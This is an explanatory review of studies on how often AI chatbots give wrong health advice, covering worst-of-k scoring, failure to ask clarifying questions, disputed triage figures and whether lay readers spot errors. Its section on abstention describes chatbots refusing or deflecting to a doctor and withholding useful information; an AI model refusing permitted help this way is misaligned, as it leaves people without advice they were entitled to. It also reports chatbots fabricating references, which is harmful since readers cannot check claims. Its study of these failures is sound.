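**Worst-of-k = (1/n) × Σ min(score₁, score₂, …, scoreₖ)**

According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), the HealthBench performance of 2025 models falls by a third in the worst case. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra doesn't include a worst-of-k score for HealthBench, which is the lowest score among k answers to the same question. It does include a worst-case score for jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into giving harmful help. The model succeeds on that measure only if it resists every attempt.

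Worst-of-k reveals random errors but can miss systematic ones. The table compares two imaginary chatbots that are each right 99% of the time. The first makes errors at random. The second is always wrong for the 1% of users who have kidney disease and always right for everyone else.

| Measure | Random errors | Systematic errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 99% | 99% |
| Share of users who would get 16 correct answers out of 16 | 85% | 99% |
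| Accuracy for users with kidney disease | 99% | 0% |

The second chatbot looks much safer on the worst-of-16 measure, although it fails every user with kidney disease. Testers need to compare results for different groups of people to find this problem.

Repeated answers can still help locate systematic errors. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), which tests medical reasoning about patient records, also measures how often every attempt gives the same verdict, right or wrong. If a model gives the same wrong verdict every time, the error is unlikely to be due to chance.

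Current models vary a lot between attempts on difficult work. In *PhysicianBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 completed 46.3% of tasks involving patient records in a single attempt, but succeeded in all three attempts on fewer than a third. Those were complex tasks for clinicians, so the gap may be smaller for consumer questions.

A consumer usually reads one answer, not the worst of 16, which is a good reason to use the average rate of serious errors when estimating total injuries. But when millions of people ask similar questions, some will get the worst answers, and worst-of-k indicates how bad those answers are.

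### When the user leaves out the important fact

Many edge cases depend on something the user didn't mention. People may not realise that a fact is relevant, may prefer to keep it private, or may not know it themselves. In the answers that Draelos and colleagues reviewed, the most common fault was failing to ask for necessary medical history.

In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) tested three models, one each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, on four cases that began with a short, vague message. They ran each case once on each model. In 9 of the 12 runs, the first reply gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions.

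One patient wrote that they were throwing up and thought it might be food poisoning. In later messages, they said they had diabetes and had skipped their insulin, which can cause diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood. None of the three models' first replies asked about long-term illnesses or regular medicines. But when the first message mentioned chest pain, all three models began with emergency warning signs.

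Chatbots can also give overly general advice when they know about the illness. In *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) put 42 questions about diabetic kidney disease to six chatbots in June and July. Clinicians judged 30 of the 252 answers (12%) potentially unsafe, most often because they gave incomplete information about medicines or gave fluid advice that didn't account for the individual.

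One chatbot recommended limiting fluids to as little as 600–800 ml a day for some patients, without finding out how much urine they produced or whether they were on dialysis. Yu and colleagues asked each chatbot each question only once, so it is unclear whether these errors were random or systematic.

### Asking questions first

A chatbot could ask for the missing facts before it gives advice. Hua and colleagues repeated their test with an instruction to ask a few questions whose answers could change the urgency. The models then asked more questions. None of the 12 first replies gave self-care advice, and all asked at least three relevant questions. But in the vomiting case, the most important question was about long-term illnesses or medicines, and only one of the three models asked it in its first reply.

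Other evidence on such instructions is mixed. In the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), four models scored higher on HealthBench Professional when they were told to ask focused questions if missing information could change the answer, and also to state their assumptions and check the user's. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which telling models to ask clarifying questions made them perform worse.

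Newer models may need less prompting. OpenAI reported in June that GPT-5.5 Instant less often failed to ask for necessary context than older models or physicians who wrote answers without AI.

People often like it when a chatbot asks them questions. Sayres and colleagues at Google had 130 US adults discuss their own health questions with two chatbots. One was an ordinary version of Gemini, which asked no questions in 90% of its first replies. The other asked specific questions in 88% of its first replies and showed its best answer so far in a separate column. Participants found the second chatbot more helpful and better tailored to their situation, but they had no clear preference for using either one in future.

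Sayres and colleagues measured what people thought of the conversations, not whether the advice was correct or improved anyone's health. They told participants not to act on the advice. The two chatbots also had different screen layouts, so the questions may not explain the whole difference in ratings.

Asking questions takes time. Conversations about symptoms averaged 5.0 turns with the chatbot that asked more questions and 3.3 with ordinary Gemini. People may also ignore the questions. In an earlier study by the same team, a chatbot mixed its questions into long answers. One participant thought the questions were rhetorical, and only 1 of 10 answered them directly.

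An impatient user can also cut the questions short. *PersonaChatBench* (2026), which tests chatbots on simulated users, describes a patient who wants to focus on what to do next. The chatbot complies and never collects several details of their medical history. *PersonaChatBench* suggests that the chatbot ask a few questions and briefly explain why they matter.

A more structured approach is to have the chatbot follow a medical flowchart. In *Multi-agent self-triage system with medical flowcharts*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot that chooses one of 100 American Medical Association flowcharts and works through its questions. In tests that used only patients simulated by language models, it handled 99.1% of replies correctly but chose the right flowchart only 84.7% of the time. With the wrong flowchart, it can interpret every reply correctly and still never ask about the real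 problem.

Asking users questions also can't uncover a disease they don't know about. The Australian statement on potassium-enriched salt calls for professionals to check a patient's kidneys as well as ask about them. Connected medical records could help if they include a recent kidney test, and OpenAI lets users correct records that are incomplete or out of date. But someone who has never had a kidney test has no result to connect.

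### Declining to answer

A chatbot could also decline to answer, which researchers call "abstention," and send the user to a doctor. This prevents it from giving dangerous instructions but may also withhold useful information. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) gives the example of someone with three days of chest pain that gets worse when they lie down. The sample reply says that it can't diagnose the problem, recommends seeing a doctor, and tells the person not to worry too much. It doesn't address the pain getting worse when lying down, which can point to acid reflux or inflammation around the heart.

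Advice to see a doctor is also less useful to people who can't afford one, and some of them turned to a chatbot for that reason.

For the potassium question, refusing to answer would withhold good advice from 9,900 people to protect 100. The answer could instead begin by telling people with kidney disease, or those taking medicines that raise potassium, to check with a doctor first. This would protect many of the 100 with almost no burden on everyone else, though it would not protect those who don't know they are at risk. Refusing makes more sense when the advice would be dangerous for a large share of the people who ask and a short warning or question could not identify the people at risk.

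## How often AI health answers are wrong

Published error rates for AI health answers range from zero to about half. Models have improved quickly, which explains part of the variation. The rest comes mostly from which questions the researchers asked and what they counted as an error.

### Common questions about symptoms and treatment

Draelos and colleagues asked four chatbots 222 questions seeking advice, such as "How do I get rid of my headache?" The questions came from common web searches and covered internal medicine (75), children's health (73) and women's health (74). Between September and December 2024, the researchers pasted each question into the chatbots' public websites without further instructions and collected 888 answers.

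Fifteen physicians graded the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. They marked an answer as "problematic" if it was worse than what a specialist would write, and also labelled the dangerous ones "unsafe". Llama's answers were problematic most often (43.2%), followed by those of GPT-4o (31.5%), Gemini 1.5 Flash (27.5%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (21.6%). GPT-4o's answers were unsafe most often (13.5%), followed by Llama's (13.1%). Claude's were unsafe least often (5.0%).

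Some of the advice was bad for anyone, such as Llama's suggestions to use tweezers to get playdough out of a child's ear and to put diluted tea tree oil on the eyelids. Other advice was dangerous only for some patients. Several answers recommended giving water to a child with constipation or mucus, but giving water to a young baby can be fatal. GPT-4o told a parent whose child had swallowed a penny to watch for symptoms, without checking that the object was really a penny and not a button battery, which doctors would need to remove urgently.

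All four chatbots gave acceptable answers to 80 of the questions, and all four failed on nine. But only one physician graded the answers to each question, so a strict grader could have raised the failure rate for all four chatbots at once. The researchers also did not have physicians answer the same questions. They think doctors give unsafe answers far less than 5% of the time, because doctors know the patient and can see the records, but they acknowledge that nobody knows the true rate.

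In Penn State's *Calling Doctor GPT* (2026), 34 students and staff wrote 212 prompts about real and imaginary health problems and submitted them with the answers they got from GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 Pro or a small version of Llama 3. Nine physicians judged 76.2% of the answers accurate. The prompts came from a contest with eight prizes for accurate answers and one for the answer most likely to cause harm, so entrants had a reason to submit unusually good or bad answers.

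### Questions that invite misinformation

Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked harder questions and got worse results. In February 2025 they put 50 questions to each of five chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek). Two experts rated 49.6% of the 250 answers problematic, including the 19.6% they rated highly problematic, according to HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026).

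The questions covered cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, and the researchers designed them to push chatbots toward misinformation or bad advice. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* notes that this may have overstated how common problematic answers are. The definition of "problematic" was also broad, including any answer that could plausibly lead someone to an ineffective treatment, even a harmless one.

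Of the 49 highly problematic answers, 40 were responses to open-ended questions. These questions usually asked for a list, and a list of five treatments gives a chatbot five chances to include a bad one. The chatbots refused to answer only twice.

Reports conflict on the results for individual chatbots. BMJ Group says 58% of Grok's answers were highly problematic, while ScienceAlert says 58% were problematic to any degree, compared with 52% for ChatGPT and 50% for Meta AI. ScienceAlert's version is more plausible because the researchers found no significant difference in quality between the five chatbots.

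The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on stem cells, athletic performance and nutrition. One possible reason is that companies selling a treatment write much of what is online about it. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) describes a test in which six chatbots answered questions about stem cells for autism, Alzheimer's disease and cerebral palsy. Of the 5,025 links in their answers, 23.4% went to businesses selling treatments. The share was 53% for Llama, 28% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, 4% for Claude and under 1% for Grok. The researchers counted sources rather than errors, and an answer that links to a clinic can still correctly say the treatment is unproven.

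### ChatGPT Health and the 52% figure

The most widely reported error rate comes from *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy et al., 2026), which found that ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. The researchers ran the main test on 9–11 January, just after OpenAI announced the product, and published the results in *Nature Medicine* in February.

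The researchers wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and the other with added findings such as vital signs and lab results. They gave the AI each of these 60 cases 16 times, for a total of 960 answers. Across the 16 runs, they varied the patient's race and gender, whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care, and whether the message included a statement that could sway the answer, such as someone playing down the symptoms. Three physicians used medical guidelines to set the right level of urgency for each case, and they agreed closely.

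The prompt resembled an exam question. ChatGPT Health had to use only the information in the message and choose one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency room now), even if it would normally ask a question first.

Half of the cases had two acceptable letters. For the other half, which had only one, the results were:

| Right answer | Answers | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
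|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| B: see a doctor in the next few weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| C: see a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| D: go to the emergency room now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

Over-triage was more common than under-triage, occurring in 24.8% of these answers compared with 9.0%. When a minor case included no test results, ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor 95% of the time.

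The 52% is 33 of 64 answers, which covered only two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. In the asthma case, the patient had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. In the version with test results, the patient also had low oxygen and slightly raised carbon dioxide, which can mean the lungs are starting to fail. ChatGPT Health often mentioned the warning signs, but noted that the patient could still speak in full sentences and recommended seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours.

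The other five failures all occurred in the version of the ketoacidosis case that included test results. ChatGPT Health recognised early or mild ketoacidosis but treated the patient's stable vital signs as reassuring. In the version without the results, it recommended the emergency room all 16 times.

A peer reviewer objected that the sample of emergencies was very small, so Ramaswamy and colleagues tested four textbook emergencies in late January: stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health got all 128 answers right. Combining both sets gives an under-triage rate of 17%, but this is no more meaningful than the original 52%, because adding more textbook cases would lower it further. The researchers concluded that ChatGPT Health recognises classic emergencies but struggles when the danger lies in how an illness is likely to progress.

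The reviewer also pointed out that changing the patient's details had little effect on most answers, so 960 answers are much weaker evidence than 960 different patients would be. Adding a statement that could sway the judgment had a larger effect. In cases with two acceptable letters, 13.3% of answers shifted from the usual recommendation with such a statement, compared with 3.3% without one. About half of all the shifts in these cases were toward less urgent care.

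ChatGPT Health was also supposed to show a crisis line message to people at risk of suicide. In one scenario, someone described suicidal thoughts and had identified a method. The message appeared in all 16 runs without test results and in none of the 16 runs with them. It never appeared in two other scenarios in which the person had identified a method, but it did appear in 23 of 32 runs for someone who had not. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) quotes one of the researchers calling the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk".

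OpenAI told Pulse Today that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, and that the company continually updates the model. Ramaswamy and colleagues had already answered a similar objection from a reviewer, arguing that ChatGPT Health was unlikely to do better with the incomplete messages real people send than with the study's complete, well-organised cases.

### Testing the same cases in other formats

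In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether the exam format caused the triage failures. They used general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google because ChatGPT Health was not available in Australia, where they work.

They began with 17 new scenarios and five models. The models chose the right level of urgency 70.1% of the time when they got messages written the way a patient might write, and 63.6% of the time with the exam format. For one asthma case, the researchers kept the patient's information the same and changed only how the model had to answer:

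| Model | Recommended emergency care when choosing a letter | Recommended emergency care in its own words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

In an early version of the paper, which reported only this part of the work, the researchers argued that natural messages fix the models' poor triage. They withdrew the claim after running the 60 original cases through six models. For this test, they used four formats with the same medical facts, and a physician checked the rewritten messages. Two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also converted the free-text answers into letters.

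| Patient's message | Model's answer | Acceptable urgency, all 60 cases | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | Letter, with the full exam instructions | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

The most natural format had the worst score on emergencies, almost the same as the original 52%. But the judges had scored every one of those failures as C, meaning see a doctor within 24–48 hours. For the ketoacidosis case without test results, the typical advice was to check glucose and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency room if the readings were high or the patient could not check them. The four-letter scale has no letter for "today", so good advice could count as a missed emergency.

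To follow the advice, the patient still has to take a reading, interpret it and act on it. Of all the free-text answers to the rewritten messages, 60% made more urgent care depend on information the model did not have, and 37% included a question for the patient. In a real conversation the patient could reply, but neither research team allowed replies.

The physician who reviewed a sample of the answers also disagreed with the original answer key, and thought same-day care was appropriate for the asthma patient who had no test results and could speak in full sentences. Three physicians wrote the key and this is only one opinion, but it shows that the line between C and D is debatable.

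Given this exchange, 52% is not a usable estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies. The argument that real messages would produce worse results also has little support, because rewriting the messages lowered overall accuracy when answers were given in free text but raised it when they were given as letters.

ChatGPT Health still did worse on one case than the six models Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested. With the original prompt, those models sent the asthma patient with test results to the emergency room in all 12 runs, while ChatGPT Health failed to do so in 13 of 16. The exam format can't explain that difference, though the six models were tested on only one of the 16 variants. The difference is more likely due to the model, because ChatGPT Health was running on a version of GPT-5 mini, a smaller model, according to the original team's log. Its overall score was close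 to the others, at 80.0% on the same 60 prompts.

The asthma case without test results was difficult for every model in every format. Over-triage was still slightly more common than under-triage in the free-text answers to rewritten messages, so the finding that chatbots send many people to a doctor unnecessarily is better supported than the 52% figure.

### AI summaries in Google Search

The evidence on AI Overviews consists largely of individual examples. In the January 2026 investigation that found misleading liver-test ranges, the Guardian also found advice in an Overview that people with pancreatic cancer should avoid high-fat foods. Specialists told the newspaper that these patients should do the opposite, because they often struggle to keep weight on and need the calories to get through treatment.

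Google responded that many of the examples came from incomplete screenshots, and that the Overviews linked to reputable sources and recommended seeking expert advice. It later removed the Overviews for some of the liver-test searches, but the Guardian found that slightly reworded searches could still produce one. Reporters looking for mistakes will find some in any large system, so these examples can't show how often the Overviews are wrong.

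For *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran 1,508 real searches about baby care and pregnancy. They compared the AI Overview with the featured snippet, a passage that Google quotes from a web page. When both appeared on the same results page, they were inconsistent with each other 33% of the time. Only 11% of the Overviews and 7% of the snippets contained a medical safeguard, such as advice to see a professional.

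When the Overview and the snippet are inconsistent, the snippet may be the one that is wrong. Many questions about babies also don't need a safeguard. But safe advice can depend on the baby's age in weeks, as with giving water, and a search of a few words often leaves the age out. The error rate of AI Overviews is therefore much less certain than that of chatbots, although far more people see the Overviews.

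### Tests of newer models

Newer models seem to make fewer plain mistakes. *Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation* (2026), a test of conversations about stroke, counted 27 invented facts in its October 2025 group of models and six in its June 2026 group. Typing errors fell from 41 to four. The June models still made three critical mistakes. These totals depend partly on how many models were in each group.

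The error behind the bromide poisoning may also have become rarer. Illingworth (2026), in *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, asked four chatbots the man's question and five common health questions in October, and none made the same mistake. But this was one writer's informal test, and a rare error could easily not appear in so few answers.

Accuracy still varies between products. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, published in November, tested four chatbots on questions about a wrist injury. Microsoft's Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash each gave inaccurate or misleading information in 4 of 11 answers, while ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity gave none. The graders considered none of the 44 answers potentially harmful.

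Another test removed half of the user's last message to find out whether models would notice that something was missing. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) gives the share of 50 incomplete conversations in which each model gave a confident answer anyway:

| Model | Confident answer despite missing information | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 2–16% |
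| GPT-5.5 | 14% | 7–26% |
| Grok 4.3 | 16% | 8–29% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28% | 17–42% |

The intervals for the top three overlap too much to rank them with confidence. GPT-5.5 graded all the answers, including its own, and the choice of grader changed the results.

Gemini 3.5 Flash did badly in both comparisons, but Flash is Google's faster and cheaper line, so Google's larger models may do better. Neither comparison includes GPT-6 Astra.

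The tests that found the most serious problems in 2026 models used harder questions, such as Yu and colleagues' questions about diabetic kidney disease and the urgent cases in CARE-BENCH. So a newer model can still give unsafe answers fairly often to people with complicated illnesses, even if it answers most everyday questions well.

AI chatbots still do poorly at citing sources. In *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*, ChatGPT-5.2 fabricated 18% to 50% of its references, depending on the question group, and DeepSeek-V3.2 fabricated 10% to 58%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions. An answer with a fabricated reference may still be correct, but readers can't use that reference to check it.

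### Why the rates differ so much

| Source | Questions | Answers collected | What counted as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draelos and colleagues | Common requests for advice | Late 2024 | Could harm a patient who acted on it | 5–13% |
| Draelos and colleagues | Common requests for advice | Late 2024 | Below a specialist's standard | 22–43% |
| Penn State | Prompts that users entered in a contest | From models released by 2024 | Inaccurate | 24% |
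| Tiller and colleagues | Questions designed to invite misinformation | February 2025 | Could lead to ineffective treatment or harm | 50% |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | Two emergencies, in exam format | January 2026 | Did not choose the emergency room | 52% |
| Yu and colleagues | Diabetic kidney disease | June–July 2026 | Potentially unsafe | 12% |

The error rate can change severalfold depending on what counts as an error. Of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, 22% were problematic but 5% were unsafe. In the wrist-injury test, 18% of answers contained something inaccurate or misleading, but none were potentially harmful. The unsafe rate is closer to *e* in the harm chain, because an inaccurate answer may be harmless.

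The choice of questions matters about as much. Tiller and colleagues deliberately used questions that bring out misinformation, and the 52% figure comes from two conditions in which the emergency was easy to underestimate. Both results are useful for finding weaknesses, but neither measures how often ordinary answers are wrong.

Some headline figures also describe only the worst system tested. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites the NOHARM study, which found potential for severe harm in "up to 24.6%" of cases across 20 language models and four clinical AI tools. That is the worst system's rate, and some of the others may have done much better.

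Graders also differ, and using AI to grade the answers doesn't solve this. *No-Harm-Jury* cites research in which agreement between different AI judges' scores was only 0.042, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Each judge was fairly consistent with itself. A lenient judge and a strict one could therefore produce very different error rates for the same answers, and both rates would look stable in repeat tests.

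Audits also miss much of what happens in an ordinary conversation. Researchers usually write a clear question and read one answer, but users may leave out details, ask follow-up questions or misunderstand the reply. *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, in Science News, describes an Oxford experiment in which chatbots identified medical conditions far more accurately on their own than when people consulted them.

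None of the audits in the table drew a random sample of real health conversations. The 5–13% unsafe rate from Draelos and colleagues is probably the closest to the rate for everyday requests for advice. But since the models are old and the questions were riskier than most, the current rate for ordinary questions could be well below 5%. The rate is probably higher for people whose illness or medicines change the right answer.

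### Omissions and false statements

As models make fewer false statements, omissions probably make up a growing share of the remaining errors. Results from Draelos and colleagues already suggested this in 2024. Llama's answers contained false, outdated or otherwise problematic content more than three times as often as Claude's. But each of the four chatbots left important information out of 18% to 22% of its answers, with no significant difference between them.

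Claude's answers left out information more often than they contained bad statements. In total, 43% of Llama's answers were problematic, so at most 43% contained bad statements. Claude's rate of bad statements was less than a third of Llama's, so it was under 15%, while at least 18% of Claude's answers were missing information. That 18% doesn't include failing to ask about the patient's history, which was the most common fault overall.

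The evidence from 2026 is less complete but fits the same pattern. In Yu and colleagues' test, incomplete information about medicines was among the most common reasons for judging an answer unsafe. The models in CARE-BENCH did worst when they should have asked a question. Illingworth concluded that the main problem with the answers he got was what they left out.

These tests define omissions differently, so they can't give an exact ratio. An answer contains a limited number of statements to check, but a strict grader can always think of something else it should have mentioned. Adding every possible warning would not make the answer safer. Draelos and colleagues counted it as a fault if an answer was so long that a patient was unlikely to reach critical information at the end.

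Automated grading can bias the count in the other direction, because AI judges are much better at finding false statements than omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested an AI judge on clinical notes. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing, the judge scored 0.811 at distinguishing good notes from those with false statements, but only 0.575 at distinguishing them from notes with omissions. It flagged 8.3% of the notes that had an omission and 6.5% of those that didn't.

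The researchers also told a judge to check for completeness in medical texts whose only errors were false statements. The judge flagged more texts, including more correct ones, and was no better at telling correct texts from incorrect ones. A written list of required warnings should help, because the judge only has to look for specific items. Someone still has to put the right warnings on the list, including those that matter to only one reader in a hundred.

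## Whether readers can recognise a wrong answer

Detectability is how likely a reader is to recognise a wrong answer as wrong. In the harm chain, it determines *m*, the share of harmful errors that readers miss. If readers recognise 40% of harmful errors, *m* is 60%.

To find out whether people can tell right answers from wrong ones, researchers need to measure how often people reject each kind. Measuring only how often they reject wrong answers isn't enough, because someone who distrusts every answer will catch every error but also reject all the good advice. A reader who rejects 60% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones can't tell them apart.

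### What a lay reader has to go on

A lay reader who doesn't know roughly what the right answer is has to judge an answer by other signs, such as how well it reads, how confident it sounds, how long it is, whether it cites sources, and whether it fits what they already believe.

Good writing is a poor guide to accuracy because language models write equally well whether they are right or wrong. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with older technology, which often fails visibly. A broken link doesn't load, and a search with no matches returns nothing.

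People often hesitate when they are unsure, so their confidence can be informative, but a model's tone may not match its chance of being right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which people overestimated models' accuracy when they read the models' usual explanations. Rewording the explanations to match the model's own confidence made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Such rewording wouldn't help with an error that the model makes confidently every time.

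Longer explanations also made people more confident in those experiments, even when the extra length did not come with better answers.

Only one of these signs, whether an answer fits what the reader already believes, depends on the reader's medical knowledge. A person who knows that chest pain can mean a heart attack may question an answer that calls it harmless. But people tend to ask about things they don't know, and a false belief can make a wrong answer look right. Someone who asks how much of a supplement will clear up a kidney infection already believes that it will, so an answer that gives a dose seems sensible.

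Omissions are even harder to notice, because there is no false statement to question. If an answer recommends eating more potassium-rich food without a warning, a reader with kidney disease will notice the omission only if they already know that potassium can be dangerous for them.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) describes a small experiment which suggests that lay readers miss differences that doctors see. Ten lay people and five physicians rated answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to 30 medical questions from Reddit. The physicians gave the three models clearly different ratings, while the lay people rated all three about equally well. The physicians flagged an invented fact in only 1 of 450 reviews, so the differences they saw were mostly subtler, such as how complete an answer was. Lay people tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians considered them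 more accurate and complete.

### Low-accuracy answers that people rated like doctors' answers

*People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, *NEJM AI*, 2025) reports a larger experiment that measured how lay people respond to inaccurate answers. The details are in the preprint, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024).

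Researchers had GPT-3 answer 150 questions that people had posted on HealthTap, an online service where doctors reply. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate, choosing "yes", "maybe" or "no". An answer counted as high accuracy if no physician chose "no" and at most two chose "maybe". By that standard, 44% of the answers were low accuracy.

The researchers then selected 30 doctors' answers, 30 high-accuracy AI answers and 30 low-accuracy AI answers. In the main experiment, 96 people recruited online each read 10 randomly chosen answers with the original questions and imagined being the patient. They did not know who had written the answers.

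| Rating | Doctors | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness (1–5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1–5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (1–5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would look for more information (1–5) | 3.94 | 3.65 | 3.88 |
| Would seek medical attention (1–5) | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

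The low-accuracy answers scored slightly higher than the doctors' answers for validity, trust and completeness, but none of these differences was statistically significant. A heading in the preprint describes the low-accuracy answers as "more trustworthy" than doctors' answers, but the results support only the claim that people rated them about as highly.

Comparing the two kinds of AI answer is more useful for judging whether people can spot errors. People rejected 13% of the low-accuracy answers and 5% of the high-accuracy ones, so they were only slightly more suspicious of the answers that physicians had doubts about.

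In a separate experiment, 98 people tried to tell which answers came from AI. They were right about half the time, as they would be by guessing, but rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. A third group of 100 saw answers with randomly assigned author labels. The label "Doctor" increased people's trust in high-accuracy AI answers, but not in low-accuracy ones.

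Two details make the comparison with doctors less alarming. The doctors' answers were short forum replies, some of them abrupt or full of typing errors, and participants found them harder to understand than the AI answers. A patient in a clinic would have a conversation with the doctor. The "low accuracy" group is also broad. It would include an answer that three physicians marked "maybe" and one marked "yes", which might be vague rather than dangerous.

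GPT-3 is also an old model. Newer models make fewer errors but write better, so the remaining errors may be no easier to spot. The participants were not actually ill, so they had less reason to read carefully than someone worried about their own symptoms.

In one of the questions, someone asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix their subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, because the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by draining the air around it through a tube. GPT-3 replied that the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. A lay reader might not notice the problem with this answer because it sounds cautious, and that caution may even make it more believable.

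### Readers who did spot bad advice

Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, got a more encouraging result. In August 2025 they showed 115 adults, mostly from Germany, the UK and Switzerland, 15 chatbot answers about five common problems. Each problem had two accurate answers and one inaccurate one. Participants rated how strongly they agreed or disagreed that each answer was accurate, on a seven-point scale.

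| Inaccurate answer about | Disagreed that it was accurate | Neutral | Agreed that it was accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | 42% | 31% | 27% |
| Rash | 58% | 20% | 22% |
| Headache with disturbed vision | 42% | 23% | 36% |
| Heartburn | 77% | 12% | 11% |
| Child with a high fever | 71% | 11% | 17% |

Overall, participants recognised 58% of the inaccurate answers and wrongly rejected 14% of the accurate ones. If neutral ratings count as missed errors, *m* is 42% here, compared with 87% for the low-accuracy answers in Shekar and colleagues' experiment.

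Much of that difference probably comes from the wrong answers themselves. GPT-3's mistakes were unintended, whereas Denecke and Gabarron had an AI tool write inaccurate answers on purpose, and some were blunt. The heartburn answer told the user to ignore the symptom and added that "Heartburn is never dangerous." The headache answer blamed eye strain or dehydration and suggested rest and water. It sounds much more reasonable, and 36% of participants accepted it.

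The problems were also familiar. Most parents have heard that a high fever in a child can be serious, but few people know how doctors treat air under the skin. Denecke and Gabarron suggest that false reassurance is easier to detect about chest pain and fever than about rashes and heartburn, because the risks of chest pain and fever are well known. Their results fit this only partly, since chest pain tied for the lowest detection rate and heartburn had the highest. Detection may have depended more on how absolute the wording was than on how well people knew the risk.

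The order of the answers may also have helped participants spot the inaccurate ones. Everyone saw the cases in the same order, and in the published numbering the inaccurate answer is always the second of the three for each problem. If participants saw them in that order, they read each inaccurate answer just after accurate advice about the same complaint, such as to call emergency services about chest pain. A real user rarely has the right answer to compare it with. Participants might also have noticed the pattern by the later cases.

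No clinician reviewed the researchers' judgments about which answers were accurate. This matters less for a claim like "never dangerous" than for a subtle error.

Surprisingly, tentative wording barely changed how confident participants thought the chatbot sounded. Averaging the published scores on a seven-point scale gives 5.4 for accurate answers with confident wording and 5.3 for accurate answers with tentative wording. Inaccurate answers averaged about 4 with either wording. People may have judged how confident the chatbot sounded partly by whether they believed it. Adding "probably" to a wrong answer therefore seems unlikely to warn many readers, although some participants wrote that such words lowered their confidence in the advice.

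Both experiments asked people to judge whether each answer was right. Someone who only wants to know what to do about a rash may not think to ask that, so both experiments may overestimate how many errors people catch at home. The lower catch rate from Shekar and colleagues is probably the better guide for current chatbots, because the errors they still make are more often omissions than false statements. Readers who know their own illness well could still do much better than the participants in either experiment.

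### Citations persuade lay readers and doctors

Citations should make errors easier to catch, since a reader can check the answer against the source. But they also make answers more convincing to readers who don't check the sources.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each reply. Each reply came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants got relevant citations, and others got random ones taken from other people's questions. People trusted replies with citations more, even when the citations were random, though relevant citations increased trust further. They trusted replies with one citation as much as replies with five.

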